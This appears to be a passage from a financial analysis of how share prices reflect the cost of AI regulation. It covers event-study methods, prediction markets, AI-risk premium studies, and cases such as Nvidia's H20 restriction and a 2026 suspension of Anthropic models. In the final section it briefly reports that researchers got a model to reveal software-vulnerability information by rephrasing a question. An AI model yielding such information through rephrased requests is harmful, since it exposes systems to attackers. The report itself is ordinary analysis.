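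Uncertainty about the rules is a weaker reason for analysts to say so little about them. Analysts routinely forecast things that are just as uncertain, such as how much companies will spend on AI in five years, although they have data to start from in those cases. Khan, for example, can use the nearly 12,000 Anthropic customers that spend more than $100,000 a year. Congress has not created a power to block models, so there are no past cases to count. European standards are also unfinished. *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026) reports that many companies welcomed the extra time before the high-risk rules apply, while others worried about the wait for final standards. The high-risk rules fall mostly on developers' customers, so the missing standards don't explain why analysts say so little about the duties for general-purpose models.

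Forecasts generally reach far enough ahead to include laws with set effective dates. Khan's five-year forecast extends well past August 2028, when the last of the postponed European rules takes effect. Brokers' price targets usually look about a year ahead, which still includes the start of the RAISE Act in January 2027. The forecast horizon matters more for a possible freeze or licensing system in the 2030s. Much of a fast-growing company's value comes from those years, but analysts often represent them with a single long-term growth rate, which makes it hard to account for a particular law.

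Analysts' optimism may also play a part. MarketWatch reported that at the start of December, at least a dozen analysts tracked by the data firm FactSet recommended buying Anthropic's shares, three were neutral and none recommended selling. An analyst recommending a share has less reason to work out what an unfavorable law would cost the company. These ratings are weak evidence, however, because most of the analysts had only just begun covering Anthropic.

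Analysts also have few past cases to learn from. The June restrictions kept Anthropic's flagship model off the market for 19 days, but the company's published revenue rates were about two and a half months apart. Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* points out that two such readings can't isolate the suspension's effect on revenue.

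## How can the cost of a rule be read from a share price?

An event study estimates the effect of news on a company's value by comparing the share's actual return with the return expected without the news. If the news made a rule more likely, dividing the fall in value by the rise in probability gives the implied loss, the full cost of the rule to the company. A single company's shares move so much for other reasons that an event study can usually detect only very expensive rules.

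G. William Schwert explained how to apply the method to regulation in *Using Financial Data to Measure Effects of Regulation* (1981). Many researchers have since followed his approach, according to Chicago Booth's *How Eugene F. Fama Has Left His Mark on Industrial Organization*. The steps below follow MacKinlay's *Event Studies in Economics and Finance* (1997).

### Calculating the abnormal return

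Suppose a company is worth $1.5 trillion, and a committee unexpectedly approves a bill that would require a licence for each new AI model. The company's shares fall 2.6% that day, while the market falls 0.5%.

The researcher first chooses the date when investors learned the news. This may be earlier than the official date, because a draft can leak weeks before a committee votes on it. If the news came out after trading closed, the price could not react until the next trading day, so researchers often study the two days together.

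The next step is to estimate how the share normally moves with the market. The usual formula is the market model:

R = α + βRₘ + ε

R is the share's return on a given day and Rₘ is the market's return that day. β is the share's sensitivity to the market, α is its average daily return when the market is flat, and ε is the remaining daily noise. Researchers estimate α and β from earlier returns, for example over the previous 120 trading days. They leave out the days around the event so that the news doesn't affect the estimate of normal behaviour.

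Suppose that β is 1.2 and α is close enough to zero to ignore. The market's fall of 0.5% would then explain a fall of 0.6% in the share. The rest is the abnormal return:

AR = R − (α + βRₘ) = −2.6% − (1.2 × −0.5%) = −2.0%

On a company worth $1.5 trillion, that is a loss of $30 billion.

Anthropic's shares have traded for too few days to give a good estimate of β. For newly listed companies, researchers can assume that α is zero and β is one, though MacKinlay recommends this only when there is no alternative. In the example, these assumptions would change the abnormal return only slightly, to −2.1%. But on a day when the market fell 5%, using a β of 1 instead of 1.2 would change the result by one percentage point, or $15 billion.

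Errors in the model therefore matter most on turbulent days. *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies* (Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu, 2025) shows this more generally. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu re-examined a study of companies' political connections during the 2008 financial crisis, when daily returns exceeded 6% on several event days. The large original effect disappeared when they used a different comparison group. They still consider the traditional method reliable for short windows when the timing of events is unrelated to market conditions.

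### Could the fall be chance?

To test the result, the researcher divides the abnormal return by the standard deviation of the share's daily noise, σ. For an abnormal return of −2.0% and a σ of 2.5%, the test statistic is −2.0 / 2.5, or −0.8. If the noise is normally distributed, the share would move at least this far, up or down, on about 42% of ordinary days. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if chance would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. That requires a move of more than 1.96 standard deviations, or about 4.9%.

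The 2.0% fall doesn't pass this test, but the news may still have lowered the company's value. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 6.9% to a rise of 2.9%. If the news really did reduce the company's value by 2.0%, the test would detect the effect only about 13% of the time. It would detect a true fall of 4.9% only half the time, because noise would make the measured fall smaller than the threshold in the other half of cases.

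Longer windows make detection harder, because noise grows with the square root of the number of days. The table applies this rule to the invented company. The half-hour figure is based on the assumption that noise is spread evenly over a 6.5-hour trading day.

| Window | Noise | Smallest significant move | In dollars | Exposure needed if the rule's probability changes by 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
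| Half an hour | 0.7% | 1.4% | $20 billion | 14% |
| One day | 2.5% | 4.9% | $74 billion | 49% |
| Two days | 3.5% | 6.9% | $104 billion | 69% |
| One month | 11.5% | 22.5% | $337 billion | More than the whole company |
| Three months | 19.8% | 38.9% | $583 billion | More than the whole company |

If the 2.0% fall had happened within half an hour of the vote, it would have been significant. News about legislation rarely has such a precise time, though votes and court rulings sometimes do. Kothari and Warner's *Econometrics of Event Studies* likewise considers short-window methods quite reliable but finds serious limitations in long-window ones.

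### From the price change to the cost of the rule

The $30 billion is not the cost of the licensing law, because the committee's vote didn't make the law certain. Let V₀ be the company's value if the law had no chance of passing, L the loss if it passed, and p its probability. Then:

V = V₀ − pL

When the news changes p, the value changes by −L times the change in p. The implied loss is therefore:

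L = fall in value / rise in probability

If the vote raised the law's probability from 15% to 25%, the $30 billion fall in the company's market value implies that the law would cost it $300 billion ($30 billion / 0.10), or 20% of its value.

The same formula explains why shares may hardly move when a law passes. If investors already thought the licensing law 90% likely, they would have taken $270 billion off the company's value beforehand, and its passage would take off only the remaining $30 billion. Langer and Lemoine (2020) point out in *What Were the Odds?* that without knowing the prior probability, an event study gives only a lower bound on the full effect. They show how to estimate that probability from option prices, and calculate that investors gave the outcome of the 2016 US election a 12% chance beforehand.

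Dividing by a small probability also magnifies errors. Even if the 10-point change is correct, the confidence interval for the $300 billion estimate runs from a loss of about $1.0 trillion to a gain of $435 billion. The central estimate doubles to $600 billion if the true change was 5 points and halves to $150 billion if it was 20.

The implied loss is also measured against what investors expect if the rule fails. For the Senate draft, the estimate would be the cost of the federal power to block models minus the savings from pre-emption, with no way to separate the two.

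### Using prediction markets

The researcher can estimate the change in probability from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. A price of 25 cents implies a probability of roughly 25%. In the example, if a contract on the licensing law rose from 15 to 25 cents after the vote, the law would have become about 10 percentage points more likely to pass.

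*How Prediction Markets Can Save Event Studies* (Snowberg, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2011) demonstrates the method using the night of the 2004 US presidential election. Leaked exit polls reduced George W. Bush's chance of re-election by about 30 points in two hours, and futures on the S&P 500 share index fell by about 0.7%. Dividing the fall in futures by the fall in Bush's chance implies that the market was worth 2.3% more under Bush than under John Kerry. Later that night, Bush's chance rose by 65 points and the futures rose by 1.3%, which implies a difference of 2.0%. Without prediction-market prices, a researcher who assumed even odds and chose among nine plausible time windows could have got estimates ranging from −1.5% to 2.6%.

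Researchers can also combine many changes in the law's probability instead of relying on one large change. They compare each day's abnormal return with that day's change in the contract price, and the effects of unrelated news tend to average out. For the invented company, about six days with 10-point changes would bring the expected result up to the threshold for significance, and about a dozen would give an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Falls in probability are as useful as rises, so a bill that nearly passes several times is easier to study than one that advances steadily. The bill doesn't have to pass. Meng's *Estimating the Cost of Climate Policy using Prediction Markets and Lobbying Records* applies the approach to a US climate bill that failed.

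The prediction-market contract must match the rule, and enough people must trade it. Its deadline also matters, because the price depends on when the event happens as well as whether it does. One week before the United States struck Iran in February 2026, a Polymarket contract for a strike by the end of that month traded at 20 cents, while one for a strike by the end of the year traded at 75 cents (Fan, Sun and Zhao, *Whether Is Not When*, 2026).

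A contract on a law passing by June could therefore rise by 10 points because a vote was moved to an earlier date, even if the chance of the law ever passing rose by only 5 points. The June contract would give an implied loss of $300 billion, and one with a later deadline would give $600 billion. Neither figure would be exactly right, because a law also costs more if it starts earlier. Fan and colleagues recommend reading the contracts for all the deadlines together.

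Prediction markets may also miss surprises. One day before the first reports, Polymarket prices correctly predicted only 56% of 208 unscheduled geopolitical events, but all 51 scheduled central-bank decisions. The comparison did not include AI laws. A scheduled vote on an AI law is probably more like a central-bank decision than an airstrike, but an emergency order against a model could come with as little warning as an airstrike.

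### Why AI laws are difficult to study

Most laws advance slowly, and investors adjust share prices along the way. If the licensing law's probability rose from 5% to 95% in steps of one point, each step would lower the share price by only 0.2%. The company would lose $270 billion in total without a significant price move on any single day. *Measuring the Effects of Regulation with Stock Price Data* (Binder, 1985) examined 20 major changes in US regulation since 1887 and found share prices surprisingly poor at revealing their effects. Investors had generally anticipated the formal announcements. If a company's shares don't react on the day a governor signs an AI law, that is therefore poor evidence that the law will cost the company little.

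Researchers can look instead for surprises, such as an unexpected veto or court ruling. But they should choose the dates before looking at the share prices. Someone who tests 20 dates on which nothing relevant happened should expect about one result to be significant at the 5% level by chance.

Other news on the same day can distort the estimate, even when the event is well chosen. If a rival released a better model on the day of the committee vote and this lowered the company's share price by 1%, the implied loss from the law would be $150 billion instead of $300 billion. Measuring the price change over a shorter window reduces the distortion only if the two pieces of news arrived at different times.

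The small number of frontier developers also makes a rule's effect harder to detect. MacKinlay calculated that, with daily noise of 2%, a test has a 17% chance of detecting a 2% effect on one company and a 99% chance with 20 companies. That improvement requires the companies' returns to be independent, but an AI law affects all the developers on the same day, when their shares also tend to move together for other reasons. If four companies each had noise of 2.5% and a correlation of 0.5, averaging their returns would reduce the threshold only from 4.9% to 3.9%. Averaging could also hide the effect of a rule that hurt one developer and helped its rivals.

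The market index is also a problem because AI companies make up a large part of it. Suppose that the licensing vote caused 0.3 points of the market's 0.5% fall. The standard calculation would multiply those 0.3 points by 1.2 and subtract the result, as if they were unrelated to the law. The correct abnormal return would be about −2.4%, and the implied loss about $350 billion. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu suggest comparing the company with a portfolio of unaffected shares that moved like it in the past. Such a portfolio would be hard to build for an AI developer, because the shares that move most like it probably include those of chipmakers and cloud companies, which the law would also affect.

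In a conglomerate such as Alphabet, the other businesses dilute the effect further. If AI models accounted for 10% of the parent company's value and a law would eliminate all of that value, a 10-percentage-point rise in the law's probability would lower the share price by only 1%.

OpenAI has no daily share price, and the table shows how much noise would build up between funding rounds three months apart. For unlisted companies, Meng used lobbying spending to set bounds on the cost of the climate bill. Doing the same for AI would require assumptions about how lobbying spending relates to expected losses, and a company may lobby for a rule as well as against it.

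### How a price reaction differs from a risk premium

An event study measures how much a share price changed when news arrived. A test for a risk premium checks whether investors earn more, on average over months or years, from shares more exposed to a risk. An order against one developer could therefore cause a large price reaction without creating a premium.

If investors begin to demand a premium for regulatory risk, share prices fall at once, but later returns rise. An event study measures the initial fall, but can't show how much of it came from lower expected cash flows and how much from a higher discount rate.

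After the paper on earnings calls, Shen ran a typical premium test in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026). Shen used 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles to build daily measures of news about four kinds of AI risk, and estimated how sensitive each share was to unexpected changes in those measures. Shen then compared the later returns of the most and least sensitive shares, and used Fama–MacBeth regressions of returns on these sensitivities to estimate the extra return per unit of sensitivity.

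Only the measure labelled "misinformation" earned a reliable premium, of about half a percentage point a month. Its peaks came mainly from news about AI policy, such as the passage of the EU AI Act, so Shen interprets it as a measure of how clear policy was. This may be right, but Shen inferred it from the articles behind the peaks, and the test doesn't establish it. The premium also doesn't measure what any particular law would cost a developer.

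Good surprises can inflate a measured premium, and may have done so in Shen's earlier study. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) found in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* that the shares most sensitive to growth in AI use outperformed the least sensitive by 0.6 percentage points a week, or more than 30% a year, between January 2024 and April 2026. They acknowledge that investors may simply have revised their expectations about which companies AI would help. Similarly, if feared AI laws kept failing, exposed shares would rise each time, and researchers could mistake those gains for a reward for bearing risk.

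## Do share prices move when broad AI laws advance or fail?

Broad AI laws have had little measurable effect on the share prices of companies that build frontier models. Studies of announcements in 2021 and 2023 found that some groups of companies did better than others, but most of those companies use AI rather than develop it. Shares of Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia have sometimes moved sharply on days with news about AI law, but other news usually explains those moves better.

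### The EU's proposal of April 2021

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. *Europe proposes strict A.I. regulation likely to have an impact* (Kahn, 2021) reported the news at 7:48 a.m. New York time, so American shares could react the same day. However, a draft had leaked about a week earlier, so investors may have already reacted before the proposal.

In *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation*, an event study published by the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Chen, Wang and Zhou (2026) examined share returns around the announcement of the proposal. Companies that combined a deeper presence in the EU with faster hiring for AI work earned higher returns. Chen and colleagues conclude that investors value "jurisdictional capital", meaning experience of EU regulation that helps a company cope with a new EU law.

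The effect was stronger for high-risk AI, for companies with a stable and concentrated EU presence, and for companies that had complied with similar rules before. Differences in size, foreign business or lobbying did not explain it. Consistent with this, companies that were well established in the EU and had growing AI staffs later earned a larger share of their revenue there when their competitors were less established in the EU.

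This is the best evidence so far that an AI law can help some companies by burdening their rivals more. But it only compares companies with each other, so it doesn't show that the proposal raised any company's value. If the news had lowered unprepared companies' share prices by 1% and well-prepared companies' by 0.2%, the well-prepared companies would still have had higher returns.

*US capital market consequences of the Brussels Effect* examined how American shares reacted as another EU law, the Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, moved towards adoption. The directive makes companies publish environmental and social data. American companies exposed to it had negative abnormal returns at the key steps. Their shares also became more volatile and their option prices shifted, which the study interprets as a rise in the discount rate. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because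 a European law could lower the value of exposed companies on average while costing experienced ones less.

Evidence from the United States is more favourable to regulation. William Ciconte, Andrea Rozario and Oktay Urcan, accounting researchers at the University of Illinois, studied state and local AI mandates. According to Gies Business (2025), the university's business school, they found that shareholders viewed laws against the misuse of AI favourably, that companies took real steps to comply, and that the laws reduced companies' risk. A company that buys AI tools may well gain from rules that make those tools safer, even if they cost the supplier money.

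The 2021 result is weak evidence about today's frontier developers, mainly because the proposal differed from the law they now face. It placed its heavier duties on high-risk applications, according to Lawfare. The EU added duties for general-purpose models only during later negotiations, after systems such as ChatGPT had made those models hard to ignore, according to Fudan University. Investors could not have priced in these duties in April 2021 because they had not yet been drafted.

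The companies have changed too. In 2021, OpenAI was private, Anthropic had only just been founded, and a company hiring AI staff quickly might have been a bank or a carmaker. It is also unclear how much jurisdictional capital would help a frontier developer. European regulators have fined Meta repeatedly despite its many years of dealing with them.

### President Biden's order of October 2023

Kris Shen, who wrote the 2025 study of earnings calls, also examined how shares reacted to President Biden's 30 October 2023 executive order on AI. (Yanhui Shen, who studied newspaper coverage of AI risk, is someone else.) The order was closer to the rules developers now face, because it required those training the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government.

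Kris Shen sorted companies into five groups by how much of their earnings calls concerned AI, and measured abnormal returns over the ten trading days after the order. The group that talked most about AI did 1.84 percentage points worse than the group that talked least, a statistically significant gap (t = −2.49). The gap shrank when Shen left out large companies, which Shen takes as a sign that investors expected regulation to fall mainly on established AI businesses. After the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, the group that talked most about AI did 1.49 points better. There was no significant difference after the presidential elections of 2016 and 2020.

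The comparison with ChatGPT helps because it shows that the same companies rose on good news about AI and fell behind after news of regulation. But the result depends on a single two-week period in the middle of earnings season, when many companies had other news. The window also starts the day after the order, so it misses the immediate reaction.

The result also depends on how Shen corrects for market movements. The S&P 500 rose by almost 6% over those ten days. If Shen's estimates overstated the market sensitivity of the AI-heavy group by 0.3 relative to the other group, that error alone would produce a gap of about 1.8 points between them.

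The AI-heavy group was also a poor stand-in for frontier developers. The industries with the highest average scores were educational services, insurance agents, local passenger transport and business services. Shen gave each company in a group equal weight, so a small software company counted as much as Microsoft.

A policy reversal would be a stronger test. *Trade Policy Shocks and Corporate Valuations* (Beyer, Tong and Zhou, 2026) found that shares in the companies most sensitive to uncertainty fell sharply after President Trump announced tariffs on 2 April 2025, then rebounded most strongly after a pause was announced. Unrelated bad news in early April would be unlikely to cause both movements.

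Trump's revocation of Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025 is hard to use as the same kind of test, because any ten-day window after it would include two other AI events. The next day, Trump presented Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to spend up to $500 billion on data centres. A week after the revocation, AI shares plunged on news of a cheap Chinese model from DeepSeek.

### Do investors demand a premium for uncertainty about AI policy?

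Yanhui Shen's 2026 study provides the most direct evidence for such a premium, but its link to AI policy is looser than its main result suggests. Shen used a statistical topic model to group the vocabulary of the 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles into 18 topics, kept the 14 that were sufficiently concerned with AI risk, and matched their words to the categories in a public catalogue of AI risks.

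Shen's study used four daily news measures, or factors, covering privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and socioeconomic and environmental harm. Each month, Shen sorted shares into five groups by how they responded to each factor.

Misinformation was the only factor with a reliable premium. The group that responded most positively to it later earned 0.49% to 0.57% a month more than the group that responded most negatively. These figures are alphas, the returns that remain after allowing for standard risk factors.

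The label "misinformation" is misleading. The factor comes entirely from one of the 14 topics, whose most characteristic words include "trump", "president", "tiktok", "election" and "policy". The factor gives that topic a fixed weight of 36%, so it rises and falls exactly with the amount of political coverage in the sample. Its peaks come mostly from news about AI policy, but Shen found substantial content about harm from AI in only 11 of the 20 articles most typical of the topic.

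The factor measures how much the newspaper wrote, not whether the news was good or bad for companies, so a strict law and an order to repeal it could raise it equally. Shen believes peaks mark clearer policy. If so, shares that do well at peaks would do badly when policy is confused, and investors would want higher returns for holding them. Policy could plausibly become clearer when a law finally passes, but a surprise proposal is likely to make it less clear.

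The statistical evidence is mixed:

- All 30 of Shen's main regressions gave a positive price for this risk that was significant at the 5% level. The result also held before the release of ChatGPT, so the later boom in AI shares can't explain it.
- The simple difference in returns between the top and bottom groups was 0.43% a month before risk adjustment, and it was not significant (t = 1.52).
- Shen calculated 75 versions of the alpha. Ten were significant at the 5% level and another 14 only at the 10% level. Chance alone would produce about four at the 5% level if the versions were independent, but they overlap heavily.

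A more serious problem is that a share's past response to the factor hardly predicted its later response. In the month after Shen sorted the shares, the gap in sensitivity between the top and bottom groups was only about 5% of its original size. The groups stayed in the same order, so the estimates were not pure noise. But investors can demand compensation only for a risk they can recognise, and they would have found this one very hard to recognise in advance.

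The timing of the returns adds to the doubt. Shen matches each day's coverage with share returns on the next trading day, which avoids using articles that investors had not yet seen. But if investors react to a new law within hours, those returns leave out most of their reaction.

Shen found no significant link between sensitivity and any industry, including technology, but sensitive companies tended to expand their assets faster. This fits the idea that uncertain policy discourages investment, though it could equally reflect uncertainty about elections or trade. Changes in the factor had almost no correlation (−0.045) with changes in a widely used index of economic policy uncertainty. That index covers every kind of policy, so the low correlation doesn't rule out Shen's reading, but it doesn't support it either.

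The study is therefore stronger evidence that political news about AI is linked to later share returns than that investors demand a premium for uncertainty about AI law. An analyst could not use it to justify a higher discount rate for Anthropic.

Kris Shen's estimate of a premium has a weaker connection to regulation. Shen infers the role of regulation from company size, assuming that regulation matters most to large companies with established AI businesses. A more direct measure in the same paper counts AI terms only in sentences that also mention regulation. In regressions that gave small and large companies equal weight, companies with more of these mentions had lower later returns, whereas a premium for regulatory risk would produce higher ones.

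Shen attributes the negative relationship to small companies, for which new opportunities matter more than rules. But among large companies, those that talked most about AI's opportunities also earned about 0.6 percentage points a month more than those that talked least, though the gap was only marginally significant. If talk about opportunities also goes with high returns, the high returns need not be compensation for regulatory risk.

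Unexpectedly good news about AI remains a simpler explanation for part of these returns, and their timing gives it some support. Borri and colleagues found that the return gap between shares with high and low sensitivity to AI use was wider around new model releases, though much of the gap built up in other weeks.

### Five American decisions

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on Sunday, 29 September 2024. The bill would have required safety plans for the largest models and could have made developers liable for catastrophic harm, so the veto should have been good news for them. On Monday, when investors could first react, Alphabet and Meta rose by about 1%, Microsoft by half a percent and Nvidia hardly at all, while the S&P 500 gained 0.4%. Gaps this size between a stock and the index are common on ordinary days. Newsom had also publicly expressed doubts about the bill earlier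 that month, so some investors probably expected the veto.

The Senate's vote of 1 July 2025 looks like a more promising event to study. Early that morning, before trading opened, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That day Nvidia fell about 3%, Meta about 2.5% and Microsoft 1%, while Alphabet and the S&P 500 barely changed.

However, if the vote had caused this pattern, Alphabet should have suffered more than Nvidia, because state AI laws mainly concern companies that develop or use models, not those that sell chips. Nvidia lost about $115 billion of market value. Even if the vote had cut the moratorium's chance of passing by 50 percentage points, the moratorium would have to be worth $230 billion to Nvidia to explain that loss, which is far too much for a company that those laws hardly regulate. Investors were also selling other shares that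 had risen strongly in the previous months, which explains Nvidia's fall better.

President Trump signed an order against state AI laws on the evening of 11 December 2025. Although this was favourable news for AI companies, Nvidia's shares fell by about 3% the next day, and those of Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta fell by about 1% each. But the chipmaker Broadcom had published results that disappointed investors, and its shares fell by more than 10%. The order was also largely expected, since a draft had leaked in November and Trump had said days earlier that he would sign one.

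These are raw price changes without the corrections of an event study, but an effect would be hard to detect even with a formal test. If Nvidia's ordinary daily noise were 2.5%, the same as for the invented company used to explain the method, its shares would have needed an abnormal move of 4.9% to pass the usual test. The moves on the three dates also have no consistent direction. Shares in all four companies held steady or rose after the veto, but fell after an order meant to help them.

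The executive order on safety vetting that Trump left unsigned in 2026 may have mattered more to developers than the other measures, because it could have delayed new models. The others would mostly have changed reporting duties and liability. With no signing date to study, a researcher measuring the order's effect on share prices would have to find the days when news reports made a signature seem more or less likely.

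The effect on a large company would still have been small. In the one-product model used earlier, a one-year delay for every developer lowers the product's value by 9%. If AI models made up a tenth of Alphabet's value, a 20-point rise in the probability of such a delay would lower its share price by less than 0.2%. A vetting period shorter than a year would have an even smaller effect.

The introduction of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026 slightly raised the probability of a law that could cause very large losses. A bill needs only a sponsor to be introduced, so its introduction is weak evidence that it will pass. Suppose the introduction raised the probability of passage by half a percentage point, and the law would cut Nvidia's value by 60% by ending most purchases of chips for training. Nvidia's shares should then fall by 0.3%. If the law would cut Alphabet's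 value by 10%, Alphabet's shares should fall by 0.05%. Both moves would be too small to detect, even though the law would severely harm both companies.

The market's reaction to European decisions can be just as hard to isolate. The Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's high-risk rules on 19 November 2025, the day Nvidia published its quarterly results. The EU signed the amendments on 8 July 2026 and published them later that month, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Investors had had almost eight months to adjust to the proposal by the time the amendments were signed.

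### The fall of 5 November 2026

The largest market move linked to AI policy came two days after the midterm elections, when the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%. According to Reuters, investors worried about how companies would finance their AI spending, whether it would pay off, and whether the Democrats' victory would slow data centre construction.

Only the last of these worries concerns regulation, and it is more about buildings and electricity than AI models. The first two were already familiar, and neither requires a new law. Three weeks earlier, IMF head Georgieva (2026) had warned in *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong* that disappointing revenue at AI developers could hit share prices. She wrote that the largest data-centre companies' share of investment-grade bond issues had risen from under 1% to 10% in two years, and that these companies invest in AI labs that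 then buy computing capacity from them. In a severe scenario, she wrote, losses could spread through this heavily indebted network.

The dates also make a purely political explanation less likely. The Nasdaq was already about 7% below its October record before 5 November. Investors had a full trading day between the election and the steep fall, and they should already have priced in a Democratic victory to the extent that they expected one. Close races, or the time needed to work out what new governors might do about data centres, may explain some of the delay.

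Estimating the political part therefore requires assuming its share of the fall. NPR put the losses at $2 trillion. If policy caused a tenth of them and the election raised the chance of severe restrictions by 20 percentage points, the implied loss from those restrictions would be $1 trillion. If policy caused half, it would be $5 trillion. Share prices alone aren't enough to determine which figure is closer to the truth, and the 20 points are also a guess.

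Comparing companies could narrow the range of explanations. Worries about financing should hurt the heaviest borrowers most, while limits on new data centres should hurt chipmakers and help companies that already own plenty of computing capacity. A law on frontier models should hurt their developers most. The indiscriminate selling that Barclays described suggests investors were mostly reducing their holdings of AI shares in general. Anthropic's shares would have shown the effect of a frontier law most clearly, but the company was not yet listed.

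## What happens to value when a government stops a product?

A government order that stops a product can reduce a company's market value by many times the loss recorded in its accounts, because investors also stop expecting sales of that product in later years. Such orders are easier to study than general laws because each has a date and names a product. The clearest examples are the American restriction on Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025, the suspension of two Anthropic models in June 2026 and Italy's ban on ChatGPT in 2023. Only the H20 restriction produced both a figure in the accounts of the company whose product was stopped and a share price to compare it with.

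### Nvidia's H20 chip

Nvidia designed the H20 for China and limited its performance to comply with American export controls. On 9 April 2025 the US government told the company that it now needed a licence to sell the chip there. The requirement also covered customers elsewhere with a Chinese parent company, and any chip that matched the H20's bandwidth to memory or to other chips, according to Nvidia's SEC filing (2025). The government said it was concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

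On 14 April officials added that the requirement would last indefinitely, and Nvidia disclosed this to investors the next day. It expected charges of up to $5.5 billion for unsold chips, purchase commitments and related reserves. Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* noted that it was unclear how many licences, if any, the government would grant.

| Measure of the loss | Amount |
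|---|---|
| Charge Nvidia expected in April | Up to $5.5 billion |
| Charge it booked for the quarter to 27 April | $4.5 billion |
| Sales it could not ship in that quarter | $2.5 billion |
| Sales missing from its forecast for the next quarter | About $8.0 billion |
| Fall in its market value on 16 April | About $190 billion |
| Part of that fall not explained by the market | $65 billion to $130 billion |

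The final charge was smaller than expected because Nvidia could reuse some of the materials. Adding the charge to the lost sales would overstate the loss, because Nvidia had probably bought much of the written-off inventory to supply those sales. The lost sales of $8.0 billion were about 15% of the revenue Nvidia would otherwise have forecast for the quarter.

Nvidia's shares fell by more than 6% in after-hours trading when the news came out, according to IBTimes UK's *Nvidia Shares Fall on a $5B Charge*. They closed 6.9% lower on 16 April, when the S&P 500 fell 2.2%, partly because the Federal Reserve chair warned about the effects of tariffs. If Nvidia normally moved one for one with the market, its abnormal return was −4.7%, or about $130 billion. If it normally moved twice as much as the market, which is closer to its usual behaviour, the abnormal return was −2.4%, or about $65 billion.

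Neither figure would be clearly significant with the daily noise of 2.5% used earlier, and markets in April 2025 were much noisier. The choice of date also matters a great deal. The government notified Nvidia of the restriction on 9 April, but investors did not learn of it until six days later. Nvidia's shares rose about 19% on 9 April because President Trump paused many of his new tariffs. In an event study that used this date, the restriction would appear to have added hundreds of billions of dollars to Nvidia's value.

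In July, Nvidia announced that the government had reversed course and promised to grant licences. Nvidia's shares rose 4% on 15 July, adding about $160 billion to the company's value, while the S&P 500 fell slightly. A fall when the restriction was imposed followed by a rise when it was relaxed is much harder to attribute to chance than either move alone.

Losses of this size are plausible. Sales of $8.0 billion a quarter come to $32 billion a year. At the 71% gross margin that Nvidia reported before the charge, and after tax at 16.5%, they would bring in about $19 billion of profit a year. Losing that profit forever would cost $190 billion at a 10% discount rate. This estimate ignores growth in the Chinese market, which would make the loss larger, and the chance that the government would relent, which would make it smaller.

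The charge in the accounts was far smaller because it covered only Nvidia's existing inventory and commitments. It also came too late to surprise investors. It reduced adjusted earnings for the quarter from 96 to 81 cents a share, yet the shares rose about 3% the day after Nvidia published the results.

### Why permission did not bring the sales back

The government began issuing licences in July 2025, but Nvidia recorded no H20 sales to China in the quarter that ended that month (Fortune, 2025). In August the Trump administration announced that it would take 15% of the proceeds from H20 sales to China, but Nvidia said later that month that no regulation had put this into effect. The company left the H20 out of its next forecast. It had sold about $650 million of the chips to a customer outside China, so the restriction had not made all of the inventory worthless.

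The Commerce Department then allowed exports of more powerful chips. Between December 2025 and May 2026, it approved licences covering 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to export, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. But the records list the chips as "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), so the approvals can't be counted as sales.

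In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of its older Hopper chips to China. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that the company then stopped shipping them, despite having American approval, and left China's data centres out of its forecast. The sales made up only 2% of the $115.8 billion in revenue Nvidia reported for the quarter. Harvey Jones, the company's new chair, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

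Investors who bought in July 2025 because they expected sales to resume quickly were therefore too optimistic, though Nvidia's growth elsewhere more than made up for the shortfall. Nvidia's forecasts now assume almost no data-centre sales in China, so another ban on direct sales would barely lower them, while a lasting agreement to reopen the market could raise them.

Indirect sales remain exposed. A Commerce Department rule of 16 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips sent to overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies. Reports differ on when it took effect. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) gives a delay of 90 days, whereas EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) gives a date of 19 November. The rule has much the same aim as the Remote Access Security Act, the bill Nvidia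 had warned about in May, so an investor who watched only Congress would have missed it.

The rule's effect on Nvidia's share price would be very hard to isolate because the company published its quarterly results the day after.

### The suspension of Anthropic's models

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered it to bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models worldwide and called the order disproportionate, according to *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (Stanciuc, 2026). American customers also lost access, although the order did not formally apply to them. GlobalCapital's *Europe must bolster capital markets in response to US AI interventions* reported that Anthropic said it had to suspend everyone "to ensure compliance". The company probably had no quick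 way to check every user's nationality.

According to *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026), media reports traced the order to researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. The researchers reportedly got Fable 5 to reveal information about software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question. Anthropic called the flaws minor and said competing models could produce the same information. The department never publicly explained its decision, according to *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026).

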